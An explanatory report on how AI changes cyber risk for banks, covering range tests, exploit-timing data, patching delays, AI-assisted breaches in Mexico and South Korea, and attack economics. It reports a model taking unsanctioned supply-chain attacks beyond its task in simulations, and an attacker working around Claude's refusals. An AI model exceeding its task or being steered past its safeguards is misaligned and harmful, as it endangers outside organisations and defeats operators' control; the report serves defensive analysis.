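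GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the attempts that ran to the end, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions is very probably above 70%. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median time of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was also cheaper to run. The models showed the problem-solving Bailey referred to during these long attacks by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

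The NCSC responded with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the NCSC also urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. AISI plans to test models from other developers, but it has not published a Zero Energy result for Anthropic's latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2.

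Zero Energy still had some of the earlier limits. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public version from helping with attacks. This was sensible for measuring capability, since someone who stole the model could remove them too, but the result does not show what an ordinary customer can do.

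Success rates also don't measure what a model does beyond its assigned task. In the summer of 2026, for example, models under test took unauthorised actions against outside organisations. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that in fully simulated follow-up tests, GPT-6 Astra attempted such actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. A model could therefore harm a bank without its operators intending it.

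### When a test becomes too easy

A supervisor wants to know whether the newest model is more dangerous than the last one, and whether cheaper models are catching up. A benchmark can show this only while scores are somewhere in the middle. Once leading models get nearly everything right, the benchmark is *saturated*, and two models with full marks may still differ greatly. AISI's narrow tasks have reached this point. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest ones every time, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a task length.

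A perfect benchmark score can also overstate what a model can do. SecurityWeek reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. Its score fell to 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, according to the consultancy noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. One likely reason is that people have written publicly about old vulnerabilities, and the model may have learned from those accounts in training. The 39% score is also more useful to a supervisor, because it leaves room to measure improvement in the next model.

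New models soon solve harder tests. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes on it, but GPT-6 Astra, the next major model from the same company, had complete success. A supervisor who looked only at whether models had solved the range would have had no warning, and can now use it to compare the leading models only by time and cost. In April AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. These would also help to show whether models can succeed against active defences, which is what matters most to a well-defended bank.

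Attacks on real organisations have lagged behind the tests. In September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. But the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC said that the AI agents' tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacks.

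## Speed: how much time defenders have

Bailey's word "speed" covers at least four different intervals:

- **finding**: how long someone has to search before discovering a vulnerability
- **exploit development**: how long it takes to get from knowing about a vulnerability to having a working exploit
- **breakout**: how long an intruder takes to move on after getting in
- **patching**: how long a firm takes to install a patch

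AI could shorten any of these without affecting the rest, and faster patching would help defenders.

If a firm installs a patch P days after public disclosure, and a working exploit exists E days after disclosure, the exposure window is P − E days, or zero if that is negative. For the imaginary bank, P was 8. E was −7 in the first version of the example and 2 in the second, so the windows were 15 and 6 days.

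Faster exploit development does the most damage to firms that patch quickly. Suppose exploits that used to appear three days after disclosure now appear on the same day. A firm that takes 55 days to patch was exposed to attack for 52 days and is now exposed for 55, which is only slightly worse. A firm that patches in three days had no exposure before and is now exposed for three days.

### Finding vulnerabilities and building exploits

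The time it takes to find a vulnerability is hard to measure because nobody records when an attacker starts to look. The evidence is mostly anecdotes about old vulnerabilities. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a note for the IMF by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), mentions two that Mythos Preview discovered. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years and the other in the video software FFmpeg for 16. If defenders find such a vulnerability first, they gain time. But once they publish a patch, attackers know there is something to look for.

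The figures for exploit development are better. The security company Tenable found a median of three days, and an average of about 21, between a vulnerability's publication and the appearance of a working public exploit. The average is much higher because a few exploits appear very late. Both figures leave out the many vulnerabilities for which nobody publishes a working exploit.

A frontier AI developer can now build exploits much faster. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) describes an automated system that reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux operating system and built working exploits for 948 of them in 30 hours. That averages about one exploit every two minutes, although each may have taken much longer if the system worked on many at once. The exploits give full control of a machine to someone who already has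 limited access to it, so they would be useful to an intruder after a break-in.

### The Zero Day Clock

The most widely quoted figures on time to exploit come from a website called the Zero Day Clock, which the IMF note used for its chart. The site covers only vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, about 1.5% of those published. It counts the days from a vulnerability's entry in CVE, the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, to the first confirmed attack. Zero Day Clock's *Methodology* gives these results as of May 2026:

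| Year of the vulnerability | Median days to exploit | Exploited by the day of publication | Average days, without extremes | Exploited vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 771 | 19% | 830 | 273 |
| 2019 | 485 | 22% | 613 | 295 |
| 2020 | 231 | 23% | 487 | 359 |
| 2021 | 68 | 31% | 304 | 486 |
| 2022 | 68 | 34% | 263 | 450 |
| 2023 | 5.3 | 42% | 127 | 505 |
| 2024 | 0.5 | 48% | 53 | 620 |
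| 2025 | 0 | 54% | 21 | 483 |
| 2026 | 0 | 68% | 2.4 | 44 |

Part of this steep fall comes from how the site counts. Attackers have had eight years to exploit a vulnerability from 2018, but one published in January 2026 had been public for only about four months when the site made this table, so its gap could not be longer than that. The most recent averages would therefore be the lowest even if attackers had not become any faster. They will rise as attackers exploit more of the recent vulnerabilities.

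The early figures are probably too high, for a different reason. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, began cataloguing exploited vulnerabilities only in November 2021. Before that, few organisations systematically recorded when a vulnerability was first attacked, so some attacks on vulnerabilities from 2018 may have entered the records years late. Both problems make the fall look steeper.

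Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, also objects that a vulnerability can be public long before it gets a CVE entry, so an attack that falls between the two dates will look like a zero-day. The Zero Day Clock site counted 320 zero-days for 2024, while VulnDB, the commercial database Jericho works on, had 89. Jericho has a professional interest in this comparison, but the point about dates is sound. The site is also inconsistent about what it measures. According to its "About" page, publicly posted demonstration code counts as an exploit, but according to its methodology page, only confirmed attacks count.

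The figures for 2026 are especially unstable. Jericho quoted an average of 1.6 days in March, the table gives 2.4 days in May, and *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock* (Gerlach, 2026) gave minus 23 hours in August. There were only 44 cases in May, so the true share of vulnerabilities exploited by the day of publication could be between about 53% and 80%.

The security company VulnCheck instead groups exploited vulnerabilities by when it added them to its list, however old they are. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers all 495 added in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. The share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4%, while the Zero Day Clock's share rose.

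VulnCheck's method avoids the problem that recent vulnerabilities have had too little time to be exploited, but it is biased when the number of new vulnerabilities grows quickly, as it did in 2026. More of the exploited vulnerabilities will then be recent, so the median will fall even if attackers work at the same pace. Garrity also told Infosecurity Magazine (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*) that some vulnerabilities in the earlier figures had appeared in public advisories before getting CVE entries, so not all of them were zero-days.

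Time to exploit has probably fallen a lot. Zafran reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, recorded a fall from 63 days to below zero in seven years. But the Zero Day Clock's drop from more than two years to nothing is too steep to use as a measure of how much faster attackers have become.

### How much of the fall AI explains

If the Zero Day Clock is accurate, the median fell by 703 days between 2018 and 2021, more than 90% of the whole decline. ChatGPT came out only in late 2022. By 2024 the median was half a day, and no model could yet complete AISI's expert-level tasks, so frontier AI can explain very little of the fall up to then. Better records explain some of it. Criminals have also learned to divide the work. According to Mandiant figures compiled by SafeBreach (2026), the median time for one group to hand over access to a ransomware gang was 22 seconds in 2025.

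A median of zero is also hard for better AI models to lower, because attackers already exploit half of these vulnerabilities by the day of publication. The models' effect would show up in other measures, such as the number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit within a week of a patch.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace at which vulnerabilities were discovered and exploited. Greig (2026) reported that attackers had exploited 141 newly disclosed vulnerabilities by the end of August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google attributed the increase mainly to rapid attacks on serious vulnerabilities that were already public, and thought attackers might be using AI to study patches and announcements. One group exploited a vulnerability in BeyondTrust software within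 four days of its disclosure, and five more groups had done so within seven days.

Google had stronger evidence in November. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google found a server containing a system of AI agents that turned new patches into attacks without a person involved. Google had not seen threat actors do this before. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. That month, *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that CISA had flagged a zero-day that AI agents had used to gain full control of a system.

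*When machines attack*, a Bank for International Settlements paper (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), describes how one person used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine government agencies in Mexico between December 2025 and February 2026. With these tools, the attacker adapted exploits to unfamiliar systems in hours instead of days or weeks. Both tools were available before Mythos Preview, so the time saved did not depend on the newest models. Ordinary measures such as patching could have fixed many of the weaknesses.

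AI was making some attacks faster by late 2026, but no published series separates its effect from everything else that changed.

### Twenty-nine minutes

Once an intruder is inside, the time defenders have depends on breakout. The security company CrowdStrike reported an average breakout time of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025. Both the IMF note by Adrian and colleagues and the paper by Crisanto and colleagues cite this figure, but they describe the change from 2024 differently. Adrian and colleagues call it a 65% reduction, which would put the 2024 average at about 83 minutes. Crisanto and colleagues call it a 65% increase in speed, which would put it at about 48 minutes. CrowdStrike had reported 48 minutes for 2024, so Crisanto and colleagues are correct, and the average fell by about 40%.

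The average comes from CrowdStrike's own cases, and its customers may differ from other firms. Better monitoring could also reveal fast intrusions that investigators used to miss. In the fastest cases, the intruder moved to other systems within seconds. CrowdStrike also reported that activity by attackers using AI rose by 89% in 2025, but this doesn't show that AI caused the shorter breakout times. Most of the attacks it detected used no malicious software. The intruders moved through authorised routes and trusted systems, and patching does little to stop someone who logs in with a stolen password.

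A bank's security team has an average of 29 minutes to notice the intruder, decide whether the alarm is real and disconnect the machine. If an analyst needs 20 minutes to investigate and a manager needs another 15 to approve the disconnection, the average intruder has already reached a second system. Automatic disconnection would be much faster, but a false alarm could then interrupt a working payment service.

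### How long firms take to patch

Patching takes far longer than exploit development. According to figures SafeBreach collected from the security company Edgescan, firms in 2024 took an average of 54.8 days to fix serious vulnerabilities in devices and networks, and 74.3 days to fix those in applications. Qualys, which sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, analysed more than a billion records from 10,000 organisations over four years. The share of critical vulnerabilities still open after a week had risen, and SafeBreach puts it at 63%. Qualys also followed 52 prominent vulnerabilities in detail, and for 88% of them, organisations took longer to fix the vulnerability than attackers took to exploit it.

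These 52 cases are a poor guide to vulnerabilities in general, because Qualys chose prominent ones that attackers had exploited. Attackers already knew how to exploit half of them before public disclosure, so no firm could have got ahead of the attackers by patching faster. The averages can also give an old printer that nobody has updated as much weight as a machine that handles payments.

The figures also combine many industries, and banks seldom publish their own patching times, so nobody outside the banks can calculate a typical bank's exposure window. Large banks may patch faster than average because supervisors watch them closely. They may also be slower on their oldest and most important systems, where a faulty patch can stop payments. Finance ministers can learn from Bailey's letter that attackers have become faster, but not how far behind the banks are.

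Governments have begun to set much shorter deadlines. Garrity notes that a CISA directive now calls for patching within as little as three days when a vulnerability is especially dangerous, for example because attackers are already using it. For a firm that takes 55 days, meeting that deadline would shorten the exposure window by 52 days, far more than attackers could add by building exploits a few days sooner. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the NCSC found that even state-sponsored attackers often rely on vulnerabilities for which the victim has not installed an existing patch in time.

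### Have attacks followed the disclosures?

The surge in newly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026 did not lead to a wave of attacks in the first half of the year, which suggests that attackers cannot quickly exploit everything AI discovers. Garrity counted roughly 200 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication, about the same as in 2024 and 2025. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all vulnerabilities. They had exploited only one of the 126 published vulnerabilities that Garrity traced to Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

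In early September, when Martin wrote about Bailey's letter, the newly disclosed vulnerabilities were still not being widely exploited. The evidence since then is less clear. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) cites Google figures showing that attackers exploited an average of 10.5 vulnerabilities a month in 2025 and 18 a month from January to August 2026. Zero-days rose from eight a month to 11. Markovic reports 22 zero-days in August, so the average for the previous seven months was only nine or ten. August may have been the start of a steeper rise, or just an unusual month.

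On 3 November, Martin reported that experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of vulnerabilities. NCSC head Richard Horne nevertheless warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Ten days later, the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a security-testing tool built on AI agents. Attackers had been using it since at least August against organisations in several sectors, including financial services. Later that autumn, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, though the attacks exploited no new weaknesses.

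Attacks had increased by December, but there had still been no mass exploitation of the newly disclosed vulnerabilities. Several things may be holding attackers back. Google found that the AI attack tools sacrifice stealth for speed, leaving traces that defenders can detect, and that many AI-written exploits do not work. Attackers also have easier methods. According to a briefing quoted in the wiki article *Zero Day Clock*, many of the most damaging recent incidents involved stolen credentials, deception or compromised suppliers, and the damage from exploitation has not grown in proportion to the fall in time to exploit.

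The delay is only partly reassuring, because investigators often discover an attack months after it happened, and attackers may exploit a vulnerability years after it is disclosed. Garrity's figures also stop in June, before the release of the models that did best in the autumn tests.

### Why speed matters more in finance

A bank that suspects an intruder has much less freedom to shut down than an online shop, which can close for a weekend and lose some sales. Other firms count on the bank's payments arriving the same day. Suppose a bank contains an intruder by disconnecting its payment system at two in the afternoon, but cannot restore it before the day's deadline. A second bank that expected £200 million from it, and planned to use the money for its own payments, now has to borrow the money or delay those payments.

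Errors are also hard to reverse. Large payments usually go through a system that settles each one individually and with immediate finality, which protects the recipient from a later cancellation. If an intruder sends a false payment, the bank may have to ask the recipient to return money that has already gone elsewhere. A false balance recorded at ten in the morning can affect hundreds of transactions by noon, and restoring the previous night's backup would also erase the day's genuine payments.

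Two recent failures show how quickly trouble in payment systems can reach other firms. Adrian and colleagues cite a 2023 problem with CHAPS, the British system for large payments, and a February 2025 outage of TARGET, the equivalent for the euro. Neither was a cyber attack, but both disrupted core markets. Engineers can usually trust records from before an accidental failure, but after an attack they first have to find out when the intruder arrived and what has changed since, while payments are still due.

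## Scale: more flaws, more attackers, more targets at once

In each version of the imaginary bank's story, one criminal group used one vulnerability against one victim. Scale increases when any of those numbers goes up. AI could help people find more vulnerabilities, which would give every bank more to patch. It could also let more people carry out attacks, including people who couldn't write an exploit themselves. And a vulnerability in a program that hundreds of banks use could expose all of them at once.

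Bailey uses the word "scale" to cover vulnerabilities, attackers and targets, but the evidence on the three differs a lot in quality. Public catalogues record vulnerabilities fairly well. Nobody has a list of attackers, and few outsiders know which banks run which software.

### Critical vulnerabilities per day

The number of critical vulnerabilities published in the CVE catalogue rose from about seven a day in 2018–21 to 10 a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026, according to *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026). Critical vulnerabilities have a severity score of at least 9 out of 10, which usually means they are easy to exploit, require no special access and could do severe damage.

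The last figure covers only the seven weeks to 18 May. That period still includes roughly 900 vulnerabilities, too many for a doubling to be chance. But those weeks came just after Anthropic gave its partners access to Mythos Preview, and the partners may have been working through a backlog of old flaws.

Aldasoro and colleagues connect both increases with new AI tools. The first followed the release of OpenAI's GPT programming interface in 2020 and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in 2021. The second may relate to Mythos and other new models. The evidence for either link is mainly timing, and they warn that the count also reflects a growing software industry and more security researchers. If AI did raise the count, it could have done so by helping people find flaws or by helping them write more flawed code.

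The scoring also changed during the count. The BIS took its data from the National Vulnerability Database, run by NIST, the American standards institute. NIST used to try to analyse every published vulnerability, but record growth in submissions forced it to concentrate on those that meet certain criteria. NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when whoever registered the vulnerability had already supplied one, as The Hacker News (2026) reported in April. More of the recent scores may therefore come from software makers, who could be stricter or more lenient than NIST. This makes the exact figure less reliable, but the growth in submissions is evidence of a real increase.

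The number of published vulnerabilities can rise without software becoming less safe. The flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD had been there for 27 years, and users are better off once they have the patch. Aldasoro and colleagues note that Firefox's monthly security fixes rose sixfold after Mythos Preview was announced, but leave open whether the pace will last. The count should eventually fall if the models are mostly clearing out old mistakes, but it could stay high if each new model finds flaws that the previous one missed.

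### How many are open at one bank

A simple calculation shows how a higher count combines with faster exploits. The 10 and 20 vulnerabilities a day are the BIS's rounded figures. Every other assumption is invented:

- One critical vulnerability in a hundred affects the bank (invented).
- The bank installs each patch 14 days after disclosure (invented).
- Every vulnerability gets a working exploit (invented, and much too pessimistic).
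- Exploits appear 10 days after disclosure in the earlier period and two days after it in the later one (both invented).

A vulnerability is open when it has an exploit but no patch installed. The average number open at once is the number that arrive each day multiplied by the average number of days each stays open. Similarly, if two customers enter a shop every minute and each stays for 10 minutes, there are 20 inside on average.

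In the earlier period, 0.1 vulnerabilities a day affect the bank and each has an exposure window of four days, so 0.4 are open on average. In the later period, 0.2 a day affect the bank and the window is 12 days, so 2.4 are open on average. This average is six times higher because the volume doubles and the window triples. If vulnerabilities arrive at random, the chance that at least one is open at any given moment rises from about 33% to 91%.

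| Critical vulnerabilities a day | Exploit after | Patch after | Exposure window | Open on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 days | 14 days | 4 days | 0.4 |
| 20 | 2 days | 14 days | 12 days | 2.4 |
| 20 | 2 days | 7 days | 5 days | 1.0 |
| 20 | 2 days | 4 days | 2 days | 0.4 |

To get back to where it started, this bank would have to patch in four days instead of 14, while handling twice as many patches. If the extra work slowed patching to 20 days, the average would rise to 3.6.

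The sixfold increase depends heavily on the invented exploit times. If the time from disclosure to exploit fell from three days to zero, the window would grow only from 11 days to 14, and exposure would rise about two and a half times.

The calculation assumes that every vulnerability gets an exploit, but the ratio would still be six if attackers exploited only one in fifty, because both averages would be fifty times smaller. The ratio does change if attackers can't keep up with the extra volume. Garrity's figures suggest that they couldn't in the first half of 2026, when disclosures surged but exploitation did not. The doubling in the count may therefore have added little to the real danger in that period. It would add more if there were more attackers, or if each attacker could do more.

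### Who is able to attack

The most detailed public study of how attackers use AI is Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 recorded actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of ratings for the user's apparent threat, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second.

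The score does not measure success. Someone who built dangerous software with Claude's help and never used it could still score highly, because Anthropic wants to catch such people early.

Most of the 832 banned users wanted help with preparation. While 560 used Claude to develop malicious software, only 54 used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, which is what an intruder does at breakout. Those 54 averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832. In the second half of the year, users asked for somewhat less help building tools and somewhat more help working inside networks they had apparently already entered.

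Guru and colleagues also found that a user's technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score (0.28, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). This fits the idea that AI lets less skilled people do more dangerous things. Crisanto and colleagues go further and treat the jump from 33% to 56% as a sign that new AI capabilities have made sophisticated attacks easier to carry out.

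The sample is too selective to support such a strong conclusion. It contains only people whom Anthropic caught and who left enough detail to classify. Somebody who asked for one malicious script and gave up probably left too little, so the average misuser may be less dangerous than the study implies. The sample also excludes careful attackers who weren't caught and anyone who used an open-weight model on their own machine. These omissions wouldn't create a false upward trend if the selection had stayed the same all year, but it may have changed. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

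The study also can't show how many attackers there are, because one person can open several accounts and a company that looks harder will ban more accounts. It has no comparison group of criminals working without AI, so it is unclear how many of the banned users would have succeeded without it. The figures are good evidence that attackers use AI at every stage of an attack, but weak evidence of how much AI has increased the number of people who can succeed.

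### Nine agencies and one operator

The number of attackers matters less if each can do the work of a team. In the best-documented example, the Mexican breach, one person took more than 150 gigabytes of data from nine government agencies, according to Crisanto and colleagues. They say the data related to as many as 195 million people, but Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) refers to 195 million taxpayer records, which is more plausible because Mexico has only about 130 million inhabitants. The stolen data also included voter records, civil registry files and government employees' login details.

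Claude Code carried out about 75% of the remote hacking activity. The attacker also used AI to turn raw data from hundreds of servers into a guide to what was worth attacking, a job that would normally need several analysts. But a human directed the campaign throughout and broke into several victims manually. Claude repeatedly refused or questioned requests, but the attacker found ways around the refusals. Anthropic and OpenAI later banned the accounts involved.

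Nearly everything known about the case comes from Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up that published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. Some alleged victims dispute those findings. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems. The reported number of victims has also changed. Paganini (2026), in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, put it at ten agencies and a financial institution, citing Gambit's early findings.

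Even if the true number is seven or eight, that is a wide reach for one person. Nobody has established how skilled the attacker was, so this doesn't show that a beginner could have done it.

Crisanto and colleagues list other standard controls besides patching that could have dealt with many of the weaknesses. These are changing passwords regularly, dividing a network so that an intruder in one part can't reach the rest, and monitoring individual machines for suspicious activity. None of these controls needs AI, but the AI let one operator find and use far more of the gaps the agencies had left.

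### One vulnerability in many firms

An attacker who works through nine organisations still has to break into each of them. In their IMF note, Adrian and colleagues are more concerned about a vulnerability that many financial firms share because they use the same operating system, open-source code, payment network or cloud provider. AI makes it more likely that someone will find such a vulnerability and use it against many firms within a short time. They think this matters more for financial stability than new kinds of attack.

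Shared software can make simultaneous disruptions far more likely without changing the average number of banks disrupted. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of 20 banks has a 5% chance of a serious disruption in a given month. If every bank runs different software and the disruptions are independent, an average of one bank is hit each month, and the chance of ten or more being hit in the same month is about one in 90 million. Now suppose that all 20 run the same program and that their only risk is a vulnerability in it, which attackers have a 5% chance of exploiting everywhere at once in a given month. The average is still one bank a month, but all 20 are disrupted together in an average of one month out of 20.

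A financial system can usually absorb the loss of one bank for a day because customers and other banks can go elsewhere. They have far fewer alternatives when 20 banks fail together. A supervisor who looked at each bank separately would miss this difference, because the figure would be 5% in both cases.

Shared software also has advantages, since one patch can protect every user and more people look for mistakes in widely used programs. Adrian and colleagues note that AI is less effective against bespoke systems, which are built for a single customer, but that relying on small suppliers for them can slow patching. They also expect AI to make old and specialised code easier to attack, including code in programming languages that few human attackers know. Some banks may have been safer because hardly anyone understood their oldest systems, and they may lose that protection.

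The IMF authors also claim that new kinds of attack matter less. This fits the cases so far, because the attackers in Mexico and in the NCSC's autumn reports relied largely on familiar weaknesses.

Guru and colleagues offer a partial objection. The most dangerous user in their study ran an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The campaign used about 30 catalogued techniques, and dozens of medium-risk users used as many or more. Unusually, Claude linked the steps together and made many of the decisions itself, which the catalogue has no entry for. An operation can therefore be new even when all its listed techniques are familiar. For a bank, though, the main effect of this autonomy is that a few people can run more attacks at once, which is close to what the IMF authors mean by scale.

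### The record in finance

The public record of AI-assisted attacks on financial firms covers only a handful of campaigns, mostly from 2026, and much of it comes from security companies or early official counts.

South Korea is the clearest case. On 14 October 2026, its Financial Services Commission said suspected AI agents had attacked 16 financial firms since the start of the month and exposed about 100,000 personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The victims included four banks, four savings banks, lenders, payment companies and cryptocurrency businesses. Eight days earlier, the reported total was seven firms and at least 68,000 people.

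The harm was spread unevenly across the firms. Shinhan Bank reported a breach affecting about 25,000 people, while KB Kookmin reported 119 affected customers and Hana 89 (Lee, 2026, *CEOs of major banks grilled at Assembly audit over AI cyberattacks*). The attackers obtained names, contact details and resident registration numbers, which are useful for fraud. Regulators had found no evidence that the attackers obtained account or card numbers.

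CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) links the campaign to ARTEX, the security-testing tool that the FBI warned about a month later. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the attacker combined ARTEX with models including DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. None of these is a restricted model like Mythos Preview. The Korean attacks are therefore better evidence that ordinary AI tools have become useful to criminals than that the newest frontier models have changed the risk.

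The case's value as evidence about scale depends on who was behind it. *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CrowdStrike thought the attacker might be a 26-year-old in the Chinese province of Guangdong but could not confirm the link. Police were still considering both an individual and an organised group, and regulators did not know whether the same attackers had hit all 16 firms. If one person did it, the reach was even wider than in Mexico. The presence of ARTEX does not identify the attacker, because more than one attacker uses it. Later that month, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described the tool in a separate spying operation.

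The Korean firms, too, seem to have needed only ordinary defences. In *AI-linked hacks hit Korean banks through loan-agent sites*, published in the trade newspaper American Banker, Pape (2026) attributes the breaches to apparent failures of ordinary cyber hygiene. Regulators who inspected 555 financial firms found deficiencies at 130 of them, such as missing patches, unsupported old systems and no security monitoring at night. This adds to the IMF authors' account by showing that firms can be exposed together even if they have no vulnerability in common, provided that enough of them have neglected the same routine work and an attacker has software that can try them all.

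Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, calls these the first known attacks on the financial sector by AI agents. Whether they were the first depends on how much of the work an AI must do for an attack to count. Gambit's early count in Mexico already included a financial institution. The security company Deepwatch had also described suspected Chinese state operators using DeepSeek and Claude Code against targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan, including financial infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* reports that passwords and other details were stolen from more than 400 Latin American institutions, including banks and payment apps.

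Those campaigns mainly targeted information. In November, India's cyber agency, CERT-In, warned of AI-assisted attacks that had triggered unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). The attackers did this by abusing trusted business processes. This is more serious for a bank than a leak of customers' names, because the payments can be hard to reverse.

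None of these cases resembles the simultaneous failure of many banks. But the record probably misses some attacks, because a break-in can look much the same to the victim whether a person or a model chose the next step. Aldasoro and colleagues make a similar point about breach statistics, which tend to reveal more about the type of incident than the tools used, partly because attackers do not report themselves. Investigators learned which models were used in Mexico because the attacker had left the conversations with Claude where Gambit could find them.

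## Economics: what an attack costs and who gains from cheaper tools

A criminal with a capable model still has to decide which targets are worth attacking. If an attempt costs C, succeeds with probability p and brings in G when it works, it makes money on average when G is greater than C ÷ p. For example, an attacker whose attempts cost $1,000 and work one time in four spends an average of $4,000 per success, and so would lose money on targets worth less than that.

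Cheaper or better models lower the amount an attack must bring in to be profitable. That probably changes little for the largest banks, which were already worth attacking. It matters more for small banks and small suppliers, which criminals may have ignored because attacking them would have cost more than it brought in.

### The price of an attempt

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens. At mid-2026 cloud prices, that would cost $5,000 to $10,000 on Mythos Preview and about a fifth as much on Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 or GPT-5.5. On cheaper models such as Grok or DeepSeek, it could cost $50 to $100. The table combines these prices with the results on AISI's 32-step simulated network, where each attempt could also use up to 100 million tokens.

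| Model | Cost of one attempt | Completed attempts | Smallest target worth attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | $5,000–10,000 | 3 of 10 | $17,000–33,000 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | $5,000–10,000 | 6 of 10 | $8,000–17,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | $1,000–2,000 | 3 of 10 | $3,300–6,700 |
| DeepSeek | $50–100 | none reported | no figure possible |

These thresholds are very rough. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%, so the threshold for the April version of Mythos Preview could be anywhere from $8,000 to $140,000. The simulated network also had no defenders. Against a bank with a good security team, the chance of success would be lower and the threshold higher.

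The costs are uncertain too. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that an attempt using 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The BIS estimate is 12 to 24 times higher for a later Opus model and 42 to 84 times higher for DeepSeek. Much of the gap may come from assumptions about the mix of tokens. Output tokens cost more than input tokens, and developers often give a steep discount on earlier work that a model rereads repeatedly during a long task. If Mythos Preview costs five times as much as an Opus model, an attempt would cost about $425 based on AISI's figures, and the threshold would be only $1,400.

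### Cheap models that fail

The table gives no threshold for DeepSeek because the calculation divides by the success rate, which was zero. If a model can never complete the attack, no target is valuable enough to justify trying. A thousand attempts at $1.19 each would cost the attacker $1,190 and gain nothing.

But ten failures don't prove that the success rate is zero. At $50 to $100 per attempt, a model would need to succeed only about 1.5% of the time to match GPT-5.5's threshold. A model with that success rate would still fail all ten attempts 86% of the time. However, more attempts help only if the failures are partly due to chance. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far through the network as the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, and if it lacks a skill that one of the steps requires, it will fail there every time.

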